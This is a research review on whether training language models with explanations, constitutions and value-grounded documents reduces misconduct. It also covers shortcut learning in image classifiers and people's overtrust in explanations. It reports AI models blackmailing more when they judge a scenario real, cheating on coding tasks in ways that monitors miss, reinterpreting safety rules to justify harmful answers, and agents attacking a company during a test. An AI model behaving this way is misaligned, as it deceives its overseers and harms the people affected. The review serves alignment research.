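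They then generated new responses by giving the model additional instructions to oppose deception, acknowledge uncertainty, work within established rules and leave final decisions to people. The researchers removed these instructions before training and again kept only the transcripts with correct actions. The new responses were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation. In one, an agent could have falsified performance data to correct an unfair comparison. The agent explained why that would be wrong and planned to raise the unfairness through proper channels. Training on the best set of these responses reduced misconduct to about 3%.

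"Reasoning" here means the explanation that the model shows the user. The researchers switched off extended thinking, the private working that some models write before they answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on explanations changes how a model reasons in private.

A third dataset was much less like the tests. In it, the user faces the ethical problem and the assistant only gives advice. For example, the user might have a reasonable goal that would be easier to reach by evading oversight. Training on just 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on dilemmas like those in the tests. Kutasov and colleagues report that this took 28 times less data, apparently compared with their largest set of dilemmas, which had 85 million tokens.

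| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas, correct actions | about 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas, correct actions with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice-trained model also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. This matters because training a model on scenarios like those in a test can raise its score without correcting the wider problem.

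### Reasons, response quality or diversity?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model must learn why good behaviour makes sense. Their results are consistent with this, but the datasets that worked better also differed from the others in ways besides the reasons they contained.

A language model produced the advice dataset. It wrote a user's problem based on a section of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, revised the problem, and drafted a response under instructions to follow the constitution. It was then shown the relevant section and rewrote the response. When the researchers skipped the revision of the problem, the trained model's misconduct rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the result from the full process. Skipping the final rewrite instead gave a rate of 19%, almost as high as with no additional training.

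The final rewriting was therefore essential, but it could have changed several things at once, giving the responses better reasons, better advice, more detail or a closer match to the constitution's wording. The drafts already came from a model instructed to follow the constitution, and training on them barely helped. On the dilemmas, by contrast, additional instructions alone had reduced misconduct to about 3%. Encouraging a model to reason about ethics doesn't reliably produce useful training data, and the quality of that data evidently matters a great deal.

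A direct test of whether the reasons matter would change only the explanation and keep the advice, length and care of the responses the same. One group of models would train on the correct reasons, another on irrelevant ones and a third on none. The random highlights that Herrewijnen and colleagues used were a control of this kind, but *Teaching Claude Why* doesn't report one. Its nearest comparison used 8,000 transcripts for every dataset and gave similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

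More varied training data also helped when it contained no reasons. In a separate experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and longer, more varied background instructions to ordinary safety conversations used for reinforcement learning. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were of no use for answering them. Behaviour in the dilemma tests still improved faster than with the plain conversations, by a small but significant amount. The advice dataset may have benefited similarly, since its problems came from many parts of the constitution, while the synthetic dilemmas all had a similar structure.

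The best-supported conclusion is that training on well-written, varied responses containing ethical explanations works far better than training on responses selected only for correct actions. We don't yet know how much of the benefit comes from the explanations.

### Documents and stories about the constitution

Anthropic also taught the constitution's contents directly. A language model generated documents that discussed how Claude should behave and why, and the researchers trained on these before any conversation data. The documents taught the facts better than the same material turned into questions and answers. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that this is because models usually learn facts from documents, whereas a conversation might only teach a model that its assistant character makes such claims.

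They then added fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, since a story can describe a character's motives as well as its actions. Many of these stories showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation, but none targeted blackmail. Training on a large set of constitution documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 65% rate isn't comparable with the earlier 22%, because this experiment counted only blackmail and used a model with little other safety training.

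The stories didn't have to be realistic or similar to the tests to help, which supports the idea that the training changed something general. But Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories mattered, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked.

A model could also recite a constitution without acting on it. To check for this, the researchers compared many experimental models and found that those that remembered more of the constitution tended to blackmail less. They take this as a sign that the models had partly internalised it. But models trained on more documents would probably do better on both measures even if recall had no effect on behaviour. The models also gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?", and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later production model. The models had apparently learned some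 of what the documents taught as facts about a character called Claude, which they didn't fully apply to themselves.

Kutasov and colleagues say that Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the misconduct tests doesn't rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios they haven't tried. Most of their experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and other developers may get different results with different training systems. The researchers can't fully explain why the methods work, and they don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewarded cheating.

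### Rules with values and rules with more rules

Li and colleagues used similar tests of misconduct on open models, which other researchers can examine. Their specification explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. After midtraining on documents about the specification and fine-tuning on simple conversations, the misconduct rate fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced the rates to 48% and 14% respectively.

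This is a large benefit, especially for the first model. Unlike the advice dataset, the documents dealt with the motives that the tests were designed to provoke, so the models didn't have to generalise very far from their training. The advantage also shrank with more fine-tuning data. As the number of conversations rose towards 80,000, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misconduct with or without the documents, provided that the conversations included written reasoning.

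Li and colleagues then compared three specifications with the same five core rules:

- The first stated the rules and what they required, without further explanation.
- The second added the values and motivations behind each rule.
- The third divided each rule into many more specific ones, and was as long as the second.

The third specification is a control for whether any additional text would help as much as reasons. Both longer specifications reduced misconduct compared with the bare rules. Values had a clearer advantage against *policy misuse*, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. For Qwen2.5-32B, policy misuse fell from 20% with bare rules to 12% with more specific rules and 2% with values. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to 2% and 0%, respectively.

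This experiment isolates the effect of reasons better than the others Anthropic was involved in, because it compared models trained on equal amounts of text. It suggests that knowing a rule's purpose makes a model less likely to look for a loophole. But training never rewarded these models for finding one.

### Training that rewards breaking the rules

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested how giving a model reasons for its rules affects its behaviour. They wrote three constitutions for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters. Each contained the same five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer certain cheeses. The constitutions differed in the reasons they gave for following these rules.

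| Constitution | Reason for the rule against harm |
|---|---|
| Bare rules | None |
| Assigned rules | The constitution assigns the rule to the model |
| Value-grounded rules | America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI |

The researchers trained the models on documents about the constitution, then on example answers, and then with rewards for following it. The models learned both the preferences and the reasons. When asked to explain a choice, the assigned-rules model cited its constitution and the value-grounded model cited benefits to America.

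Next, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the models for breaking a rule. In one version, a model earned reward by answering harmful requests in a particular style, but had to keep refusing other harmful requests. In the other, it could pass coding tasks by cheating.

The share of styled harmful requests that the original gpt-oss-20b answered in a seriously harmful way rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The models trained on constitutions were at 60% by then, and by 120 steps they had reached about the same rate as the original model. When training also rewarded following the constitution on some of the other requests, the rate still rose to 65%. Reminding the models of their constitution afterwards didn't bring back their refusals.

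Even the temporary resistance may have had little to do with the rule against harm. Khursheed and colleagues trained another model on a constitution without that rule, and it learned the harmful behaviour about as slowly as the others. The additional training may have slowed later learning in general.

The constitution had a clearer effect on the models' private reasoning. In 92% of the harmful answers from constitution-trained models, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for example because the weapon was small or the crime wasn't violent. The figure was 34% for the original model, which had been rewarded for breaking rules in the same way. It often treated the request as an ordinary technical problem and gave no justification.

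The constitution-trained models had therefore retained their rules but learned to interpret them so narrowly that the rewarded answer was allowed. An observer who read only the stated rules would have expected refusals. But the reasoning is visible, so a developer who monitors it during training could notice when a model starts to interpret its rules too narrowly.

On one set of programming tasks, automated monitors caught a smaller share of the cheating by the constitution-trained models than by the original model. The constitution-trained models seem to have cheated on tasks where it is harder to detect. Adding conversations that rewarded following the rule against gaming evaluations didn't reduce cheating on the code.

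Giving a reason made little difference. In the first version, the three kinds of model ended up about equally harmful and about equally likely to argue that the rule against harm didn't apply. In the coding version, which left out the bare-rules model, the other two cheated by similar amounts. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that values greatly reduced policy misuse. One possible explanation is that a reason helps a model interpret a rule when nothing in its training opposes the rule, but has little effect once the model is rewarded for breaking it.

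The reasons may also have been poor. A person who avoids harming others usually does so because harm is bad for the people harmed, not because it might damage a country's reputation. A model that accepted protecting trust in American AI as the reason to avoid harm could decide that one private answer wouldn't affect that trust, and the rule would then have no purpose in that case. Later training also often weakened the preference for America, which was supposed to support the other four rules. This experiment can't rule out that a constitution explaining what harm does to its victims would have held up better.

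Further caution is warranted because Khursheed and colleagues used one fairly small model and trained it only once on each constitution, so they could easily have missed a modest difference between reasons. They also deliberately made the opposing rewards artificial. Half of the requests in the first version had the rewarded style, and every coding task in the second allowed cheating.

Some of the constitution's effects persisted. After the coding training, constitution-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model on short written tasks that were unlike those where cheating had been rewarded. After the training on harmful requests, they lied hardly any more than before, while the original model lied more often. Most of the damage was in the kind of behaviour the rewards had targeted.

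### Does the effect last?

Developers usually follow document training with several other stages, so an effect that disappears during those stages is of little use. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning, and that the models continued to improve. But that experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, which the constitution also encourages. The result shows that the two kinds of training work well together, but it doesn't show whether the benefits would persist if the rewards conflicted with the constitution.

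Earlier research had tested whether documents about AI behaviour can shape a model's values. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models behaved better after training on documents about well-behaved AI and worse after training on documents about badly behaved AI, and that these effects survived later training. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a larger test with some of the same documents. One model trained on about 340 million tokens describing AI systems that chose a good action, another trained on the same amount describing bad choices, and a third trained without such documents. All three then trained on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

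On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the model trained on good examples did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst. In conversations further from the documents, these two models usually behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the third. When the models acted as agents, all three had indistinguishable average results.

The conversation results are a reason to interpret success carefully. If documents about bad behaviour help as much as documents about good behaviour, the benefit may come from making ethical questions more prominent rather than from teaching the model what to do. Comparing the trained model only with one trained on neither kind of document would not reveal this. The documents gave the characters' reasons for choosing one action over the other, but they were all fictional scenarios of one kind and didn't explain a constitution. OpenAI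 suggests that other kinds of document might work better.

Unrelated training can also remove a value. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that linked compassion for animals with good outcomes. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and answers. This advantage disappeared after both versions were trained on 5,000 ordinary instruction examples, none of which concerned animals. The first version had learned from 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the second from only 0.19 million, so the document format may not explain the first version's higher initial score.

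In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) measured how much contradictory training it takes to reverse such an effect. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, loosely based on egalitarian ideas, and another described dispatchers who minimise cost. They then fine-tuned models on 8,192 assignments for which following the charter and minimising cost led to the same choice.

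In later tests where the charter's crew and the cheapest crew differed, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, usually followed whichever set of documents it had trained on. It chose the charter's crew 90% of the time after training on the charter documents, and the cheapest crew 92% of the time after training on the cost documents. In the cheese experiment, documents also settled an ambiguity that the demonstrations left open.

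The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2%, with ones that contradicted the documents. The rate at which the charter model followed its charter fell from 90% to 13%, even though it had trained on 190 million tokens of documents. For the model trained on cost documents, the rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. In conversation, the charter model's answers still described its rules correctly and expressed a preference for them over profit, so a developer who only asked about its values wouldn't have noticed the change.

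Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model will apply rules nobody has demonstrated, which is the main hope behind this kind of training. They gave GLM-4.5-Air fully correct demonstrations of five of the charter's rules but none of the other two. The model followed the missing rules 53% of the time if it had first been trained on the charter documents and 19% if it had not. For a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank further when the documents described the two rules without showing examples of anyone following them. In another experiment with an invented programming language, fine-tuning on some rules made models less likely to follow the others.

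These results come mainly from one simple, artificial task and usually one training run per condition. Baines and colleagues didn't compare rules with reasons to rules without them, so a richer explanation of the charter might have transferred better. Their documents might also be worse than those large developers use. Still, 2% of the examples in a large training dataset can easily conflict with a constitution, and a developer can't assume that the documents will outweigh them.

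### Can rewards teach a norm?

Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that the problem is more fundamental than weak documents or unlucky data. They distinguish a *norm* from a *price*. An employee who treats confidentiality as a price will reveal a client's secret if the deal is worth more than the penalty, while one who treats it as a norm doesn't count the profit as a reason to reveal it. A norm may still give way to another norm, for instance when the secret is a threat to someone's life.

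The argument has four main steps:

1. Reinforcement learning changes a model only through the rewards it assigns to the behaviour it scores.
2. A reward can represent a prohibited act only as a cost, so a large enough gain can outweigh it.
3. Training imposes the cost only when someone or something notices the violation.
4. Training also rewards finished tasks, and some tasks can be finished only through a violation that nobody notices.

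In an invented example, an email agent's deal has stalled and will close only if the agent reveals a client's secret. The agent earns a reward of 10 for closing the deal and loses 30 if the scoring detects a violation.

| Situation | Reward for an agent that never reveals the secret | Reward for an agent that reveals it only when unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Scored, violation would be noticed | 0 | 0 |
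| Scored, violation would go unnoticed | 0 | 10 |
| Not scored | No effect on training | No effect on training |

Training treats the two agents identically in the first and third situations and favours the second agent in the second situation. Better detection makes the second situation rarer. But if a real-world deal is worth 40, an agent that only weighs gains against penalties will reveal the secret even when it is certain to be caught.

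Baum and colleagues cite behaviour that fits this account. In one study, Claude Opus 4 first had to judge whether a blackmail scenario was real. It blackmailed in 55.1% of runs when it decided the scenario was real, and in 6.5% when it decided it was a test. Because the model made this judgement itself, the two groups of runs might have differed in other ways. Baum and colleagues also discuss the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their permitted task, or even unethical, but this rarely changed what they did.

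Baum and colleagues recommend making it impossible to violate norms that no gain should override. For instance, software outside the model could block messages to unauthorised recipients and let a person decide on exceptions. They also recommend letting agents stop and return a task they can't finish legitimately, which would make violations less rewarding but not impossible.

The best reply begins with the paper's own exception, which is that training on demonstrations, or on documents that explain a norm, doesn't penalize violations. The claim about penalties therefore doesn't apply to most of the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* and *Model Spec Midtraining*.

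The dispatcher experiment provides some evidence that such training can make a model follow a rule without weighing it against cost. Baines and colleagues varied how much more the charter's crew cost than the cheapest one. After training on charter documents and ambiguous demonstrations, the model followed the charter about as often when the difference was larger as when it was smaller. After training on the 2% of contradictory demonstrations, its choices became sensitive to cost. The experiment tested a limited range of costs, so a larger difference might have outweighed the charter in the first model too.

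Explanations could also matter when two policies earn the same reward. Baum and colleagues accept that which one the model learns then depends on its *inductive biases*, its tendencies to learn some patterns more readily than others, and they say these could favour either policy. The cheese and dispatcher experiments show that documents can influence this kind of choice. A developer could therefore use explanations to favour unconditional compliance, as long as the later rewards don't favour violations.

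A reward's form does not fully determine what a model learns from it. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that something like a constraint might develop inside a network, although they say that nothing in the reward would select for it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements outside the training domains that persisted under adversarial pressure. A model that had learned only a set of separate penalties would be less likely to generalise in this way.

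This reply weakens the claim that training can't instil norms, but two parts of the argument remain strong. First, if unnoticed violations earn reward during training, the data favour conditional compliance, and the experiments by Baines and by Khursheed show how quickly contradictory training can override what documents taught. Second, good behaviour in a test can't establish how a model would behave when it was sure that nobody would notice, because researchers always record the result. A model that has learned the reasons behind its rules might comply whether or not anyone would notice, but so far no test of behaviour alone can distinguish it from one that complies only when it expects violations to be noticed.

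## Why developers overestimate what explanation-based training achieved

Developers often check a model trained on explanations using the same attribution method, images from the same hospitals, or the same kinds of scenarios as in training. A model can pass such checks without relying on the evidence people marked. The table lists five common practices, the false conclusion each can lead to, and an observation that would show the conclusion is false.

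| Practice | False conclusion | Observation that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a model with the guided attribution method | The model now relies on the lungs | A held-out attribution method shows little change |
| Testing only on familiar data | The shortcut is gone | Accuracy falls when the shortcut stops matching the label |
| Choosing the penalty strength by the measure later reported | The penalty produced the whole gain | The gain shrinks on data that played no part in the choice |
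| Training on scenarios that resemble the evaluation | The model behaves well in general | The model misbehaves when the same problem appears in a different setting |
| Reading a human-looking explanation as human-like reasoning | The model decides for the reason it gives | Removing the cited evidence leaves the output unchanged |

### A measure that training has optimised

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later generalised this to say that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the idea to AI benchmarks, which are valid only while scores correlate with the ability being tested. Optimising for the benchmark weakens that correlation. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's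 Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) extends the claim to benchmarks that score explanations.

In an ordinary model, attributions can show what the model relies on because the same computation produces both. An explanation loss acts on the attributions directly, so training can lower the loss either by making the model depend less on the hospital tag or by changing the attributions while the model keeps using the tag. The attribution score improves either way. This would explain why the attention penalty that Ferreira and colleagues tested greatly improved agreement with human highlights when measured with attention, but not when measured with input-times-gradient.

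A measure can still be useful after a model has been optimised for it. On the decoy digits, the gradient penalty changed the model's behaviour as well as its gradients. The methods that Viviano and colleagues tested improved performance after a distribution shift, though the gains didn't track changes in the attributions. But developers can't tell from the score alone how much of its rise came from a change in what the model relies on.

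Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, trained a network to sort photographs into five classes, and it learned to recognise horses by a source tag in the bottom left corner. They then retrained it with a penalty on the tag. The new explanation maps no longer highlighted the tag, and test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Accuracy would be expected to fall if the network had stopped using a useful shortcut, but a penalty can also lower accuracy by disrupting training in other ways. A more direct test of whether the network still uses the tag would be to paste it onto other photographs and count how many are then classified as horses.

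### Tests that resemble the training

Schramowski and colleagues did run a direct test on another task, in which networks had to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from diseased ones. An ordinary network scored 99% on familiar images, and one trained with corrected explanations scored 95%. They then replaced the background with an average taken from the training images. The ordinary network fell to 50%, which is chance level, and the corrected one to 82%. Someone who had tested only on familiar images would have preferred the wrong network and overestimated the corrected one by 13 points. The gap between the networks depends on the replacement background. When the average came only from the areas around the leaves, the ordinary network scored 81% and the corrected one 87%.

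A developer who tries several penalty strengths and reports the best one will overestimate the gain even if the penalty does nothing. Suppose five strengths have the same true accuracy, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. For five standard normal errors $z_1,\dots,z_5$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(z_1,\dots,z_5)] \approx 1.16$$

so the best result will on average be 1.16 points too high. Selection of this kind could account for part of the small gains that Dembinsky and colleagues reported for attribution penalties. The bias is smaller when all five models face the same test images, because some of their errors are shared. Choosing the strength by how well the attributions match human marks is riskier, since a stronger penalty tends to improve the match whatever it does to behaviour.

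Training examples can also resemble the test items without duplicating them. A developer might black out the hospital tags in some training images, then test on new images with the tags blacked out. A good score would show that the model can handle images with a black rectangle, but the model might still respond to a real tag from another hospital. Anthropic was trying to avoid a similar problem when it trained Claude on advice unlike its misconduct tests.

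People also read more into human-looking explanations than they contain. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who sees that age has a SHAP value of −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient. The doctor might infer that similar patients of about the same age have similar values, which can be false. Another common mistake is to treat SHAP values as evidence of causes in the real world. Both mistakes are possible even when the values are calculated correctly. Similarly, someone who reads a written reason such as "the lower right lung is cloudy" may assume that the model went through a whole process of diagnosis when it didn't.

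### How data scientists use explanations

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied data scientists who used one of two explanation tools: SHAP, or a model that adds up a separate function for each feature, so that a chart can show exactly how each feature affects the score. The researchers interviewed six data scientists about problems they met at work, then built those problems into a task where a model used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. For 10% of the high earners, the researchers replaced their age with 38, the average, which made the model's predictions jump at that age.

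Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and the model. They found 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion about a problem counted as finding it. Four noticed the problem with age, and only one noticed that the same kind of employer appeared under several names. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One of them said of the jump at age 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

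The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it no less ready for deployment. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model favourably for deployment. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores in the explanation of a single prediction meant. People with more machine learning experience tended to be more cautious about deployment.

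Everyone in this study had an explanation tool, so it can't show whether people would have done better without one. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a preregistered experiment in which 119 practitioners answered questions about a dataset and a model. Those with static charts from an explanation tool spent about a fifth as long on the task as those without a tool, and were 17% less accurate.

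The researchers attribute this to *bounded rationality*: people have limited time and attention, so they settle for an answer that seems good enough, and a chart gives them one quickly. They had hoped interactive tools would encourage more careful thought, but these didn't solve the problem. Exploratory analyses also suggested that experience with machine learning gave little protection, which casts some doubt on the more hopeful result from 2020. Accurate answers tended to come with lower confidence and more scepticism.

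### Can people find a shortcut they don't know about?

Developers who train on explanations have usually identified at least one shortcut already, but a shortcut nobody has noticed may be the greater danger. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would reveal such shortcuts in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on images of hands, knees and dogs with a planted shortcut, which was a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check that a network used the shortcut, they added it to clean images and measured how often the prediction switched to the class the shortcut indicated. They counted a network as faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every shortcut.

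They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Shown with the predictions | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
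|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Explanations helped somewhat by lowering the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3. But 3 is neutral, and people who saw influential training images also gave the normal model a 3. Participants clearly rejected the faulty model only when they had both a warning and scores for named concepts. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm that a model uses a visible shortcut if someone already suspects it.

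In a separate comparison without participants, attribution maps often highlighted the tag even in networks that didn't use it, so explanations can also cause false alarms. Attributions may help the X-ray developer investigate the hospital tag, but they may be less useful for a faint scanner pattern that nobody has thought of, particularly since blur was much harder to detect than a tag.

### More recent evidence

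*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, July 2026) shows how much trust irrelevant information can produce. Its 83 crowdworkers saw a model that predicted which law graduates would pass the bar exam. The model predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, less often than if it had predicted that everyone would pass (94.8%).

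Each participant judged eight candidates. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and basic facts about where the model came from. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw these plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All the added information was accurate, but none of it revealed the rule, and no participant fully worked it out. The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and trusted it more than the first group did. When the model was wrong, the third group followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the others.

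Correll and colleagues designed these explanations to mislead, and crowdworkers have less training than the people who build models. The result is still relevant to developers, because every statement in the explanations was true. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), which examines attributions that a language model has rewritten as prose, cites several similar findings. In one study it reviews, explanations made people more likely to accept incorrect recommendations without improving the combined performance of people and AI. In research from 2025, users found explanations with no useful content as satisfying as ones they could act on.

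### From users to developers

No study seems to have measured whether developers of explanation-trained models overestimate what the training achieved. The risk that they do is inferred from evidence about people who use explanations of other models.

The closest evidence is a study of 17 undergraduates in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018). The students watched a model learning to classify images of nine black or white squares. The correct rule was that both top corners had to be white. Each student saw three versions of the same five rounds of learning, with identical images, predictions and corrections. The first version had no explanations. In the second, the explanations eventually highlighted the two top corners, and in the third they never did.

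After the version without explanations, 35% of the students believed that the model had learned the correct rule, compared with 65% when the explanations matched the rule and 12% when they didn't. The model behaved identically in all three versions, so the explanations alone changed the students' beliefs. Teso and Kersting see this as evidence that explanations adjust trust appropriately, which is reasonable if the explanations are faithful. But an explanation loss produces the kind of match that persuaded the students, whether or not the model follows the rule. The sample was tiny, however, and the model had learned only from labels.

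Developers might be more cautious than these students, since they know they trained the explanations to match. Correcting a model may also make people more aware of its faults. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) found that people who gave feedback to a learning system trusted it less than people who didn't, whether or not its accuracy changed. But *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found in a study of 327 people that accuracy affected trust most. If that is true of developers too, high accuracy on images from the original hospitals may reassure them even when they doubt the attributions.

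### When explanations do reveal faults

The sugar beet experiment is good evidence against the claim that developers overestimate what this training achieved. Schramowski and colleagues became suspicious because 99% accuracy seemed too good for such a difficult task. Explanation maps then showed that the network was using the nutrient gel around the leaves, a shortcut nobody had deliberately put in the data. They then tested the corrected network with a changed background. They also marked one result, on ordinary colour photographs, as a case where training had not fully removed the model's use of the background.

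Newer methods may be better at finding unknown shortcuts because they combine explanations from many examples. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, extracted the parts of recordings that explained a classifier's decisions. Language models that can process audio described these segments, and another language model compiled a list of recurring concepts for a person to check. The method reliably found learned shortcuts, such as using laughter to predict applause. Noticing that "laughter" keeps recurring is much easier than spotting a faint pattern in a single map. But an explanation loss could defeat this method too, if it moved the attributions away from the laughter while the classifier still used it.

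*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the pessimistic conclusion of Adebayo and colleagues, and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It evaluates the explanation methods, not whether people would notice what the explanations contain. People can learn to use an explanation tool well, however. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), most of ten practitioners answered questions successfully with one, although they struggled with some of the statistical concepts behind it. The study recommends well-designed tutorials even for experienced users.

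Many researchers describe their results carefully. In one set of tests with planted shortcuts, *Machine Learning from Explanations* concludes only that its models learned "more of the true reasons", and Kutasov and colleagues were similarly cautious about their misconduct tests. Developers can therefore reduce the risk of overestimation, which is most likely when they have only an accuracy score and a convincing picture, and little time to look further.

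### What overestimation costs

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that reliance on shortcuts can harm patients and compromise safety. The harm depends on how people act once they believe the shortcut is gone. A hospital might use the X-ray classifier on patients unlike those in the tests, or stop asking a radiologist to check images that the classifier labels healthy.

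Suppose a hospital examines 10,000 patients, of whom 500 have pneumonia. Its managers expect the classifier to detect 90% of these cases, but at this hospital it detects only 70%. A radiologist who checks the images would find 80% of the cases the classifier misses.

| | Missed with a radiologist's check | Missed without it | Additional missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the managers expect | 10 | 50 | 40 |
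| What happens | 30 | 150 | 120 |

The managers might accept 40 additional missed cases in return for the radiologist's time, but the real number is three times as high.

A language model developer might similarly remove a filter on outgoing messages because an agent explains the confidentiality rule well. This is unwise because a model in the dispatcher experiment still described its charter correctly after it had mostly stopped following it.

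Explanation-based training can also weaken a safeguard that people still rely on. Before training, an attribution map might have highlighted the hospital tag and alerted a radiologist to a doubtful diagnosis. If training moves the highlight to the lungs but the model still uses the tag, the diagnosis is just as doubtful, and the radiologist no longer gets the warning.

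## Tests that can support or refute a claim of human-like behaviour

To find out whether the X-ray classifier still uses the hospital tag, a developer needs a claim that a test could prove false. "The model diagnoses pneumonia as a radiologist would" is too vague, because almost any result fits some reading of it. A testable claim names four things:

- the task, such as deciding whether an adult's chest X-ray shows pneumonia
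- the population of inputs, such as all adult chest X-rays taken at one hospital over a year
- the human comparison group, such as the radiologists who work there
- the permitted failure rate, such as a changed diagnosis in at most 1% of patients after a tag swap.

The developer should fix all four before seeing any results. The comparison group matters because radiologists disagree with each other. If each radiologist agrees with the majority of a panel on 90% of images, a model that also agrees on 90% does as well as a typical member.

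Different claims need different tests.

| Claim | Test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives radiologists' answers at a new hospital | Compare labels on a random sample of that hospital's images | They disagree more often than the limit allows |
| Its explanations match radiologists' marks | Use held-out attribution methods | Agreement rises no more than it varies between ordinary models |
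| It relies on the lungs and not the tag | Replace each and record the output | Tag swaps change too many diagnoses, or clearing the lungs changes too few |
| It responds to changes as radiologists do | Give both the same altered images | It disagrees with radiologists more than they do with each other |
| Its written reasons describe its behaviour | Measure simulatability | Observers predict no better after reading them |
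| The human reasons caused an improvement | Train control groups | Irrelevant reasons help as much |
| No tag in a stated range changes this patient's diagnosis | Compute a certificate and search for exceptions | One tag in the range changes it |

### Attribution methods kept out of training

Before training, the developer sets aside at least one attribution method that works differently from the one used in the explanation loss. If the loss uses gradients, a method that hides parts of the image is better than another gradient method, because Dembinsky and colleagues found that gains carry over more easily between gradient methods. After training, the developer measures agreement with the human marks for several ordinary models and several explanation-trained ones. The gap between the two groups should be larger than the gaps among ordinary models with different random seeds.

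If it isn't, the explanation loss has probably changed little beyond the guided method's scores. If it is, the claim about explanations has passed this test, but the claim about behaviour still needs a separate one.

### Removing and replacing evidence

To test reliance, the developer changes the evidence and runs the model again. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with human highlights, measure the effect with comprehensiveness. If $m(x)_j$ is the probability that the model gives to its original prediction $j$, and $x\setminus r$ is the text without the highlighted words $r$, then

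$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x\setminus r)_j$$

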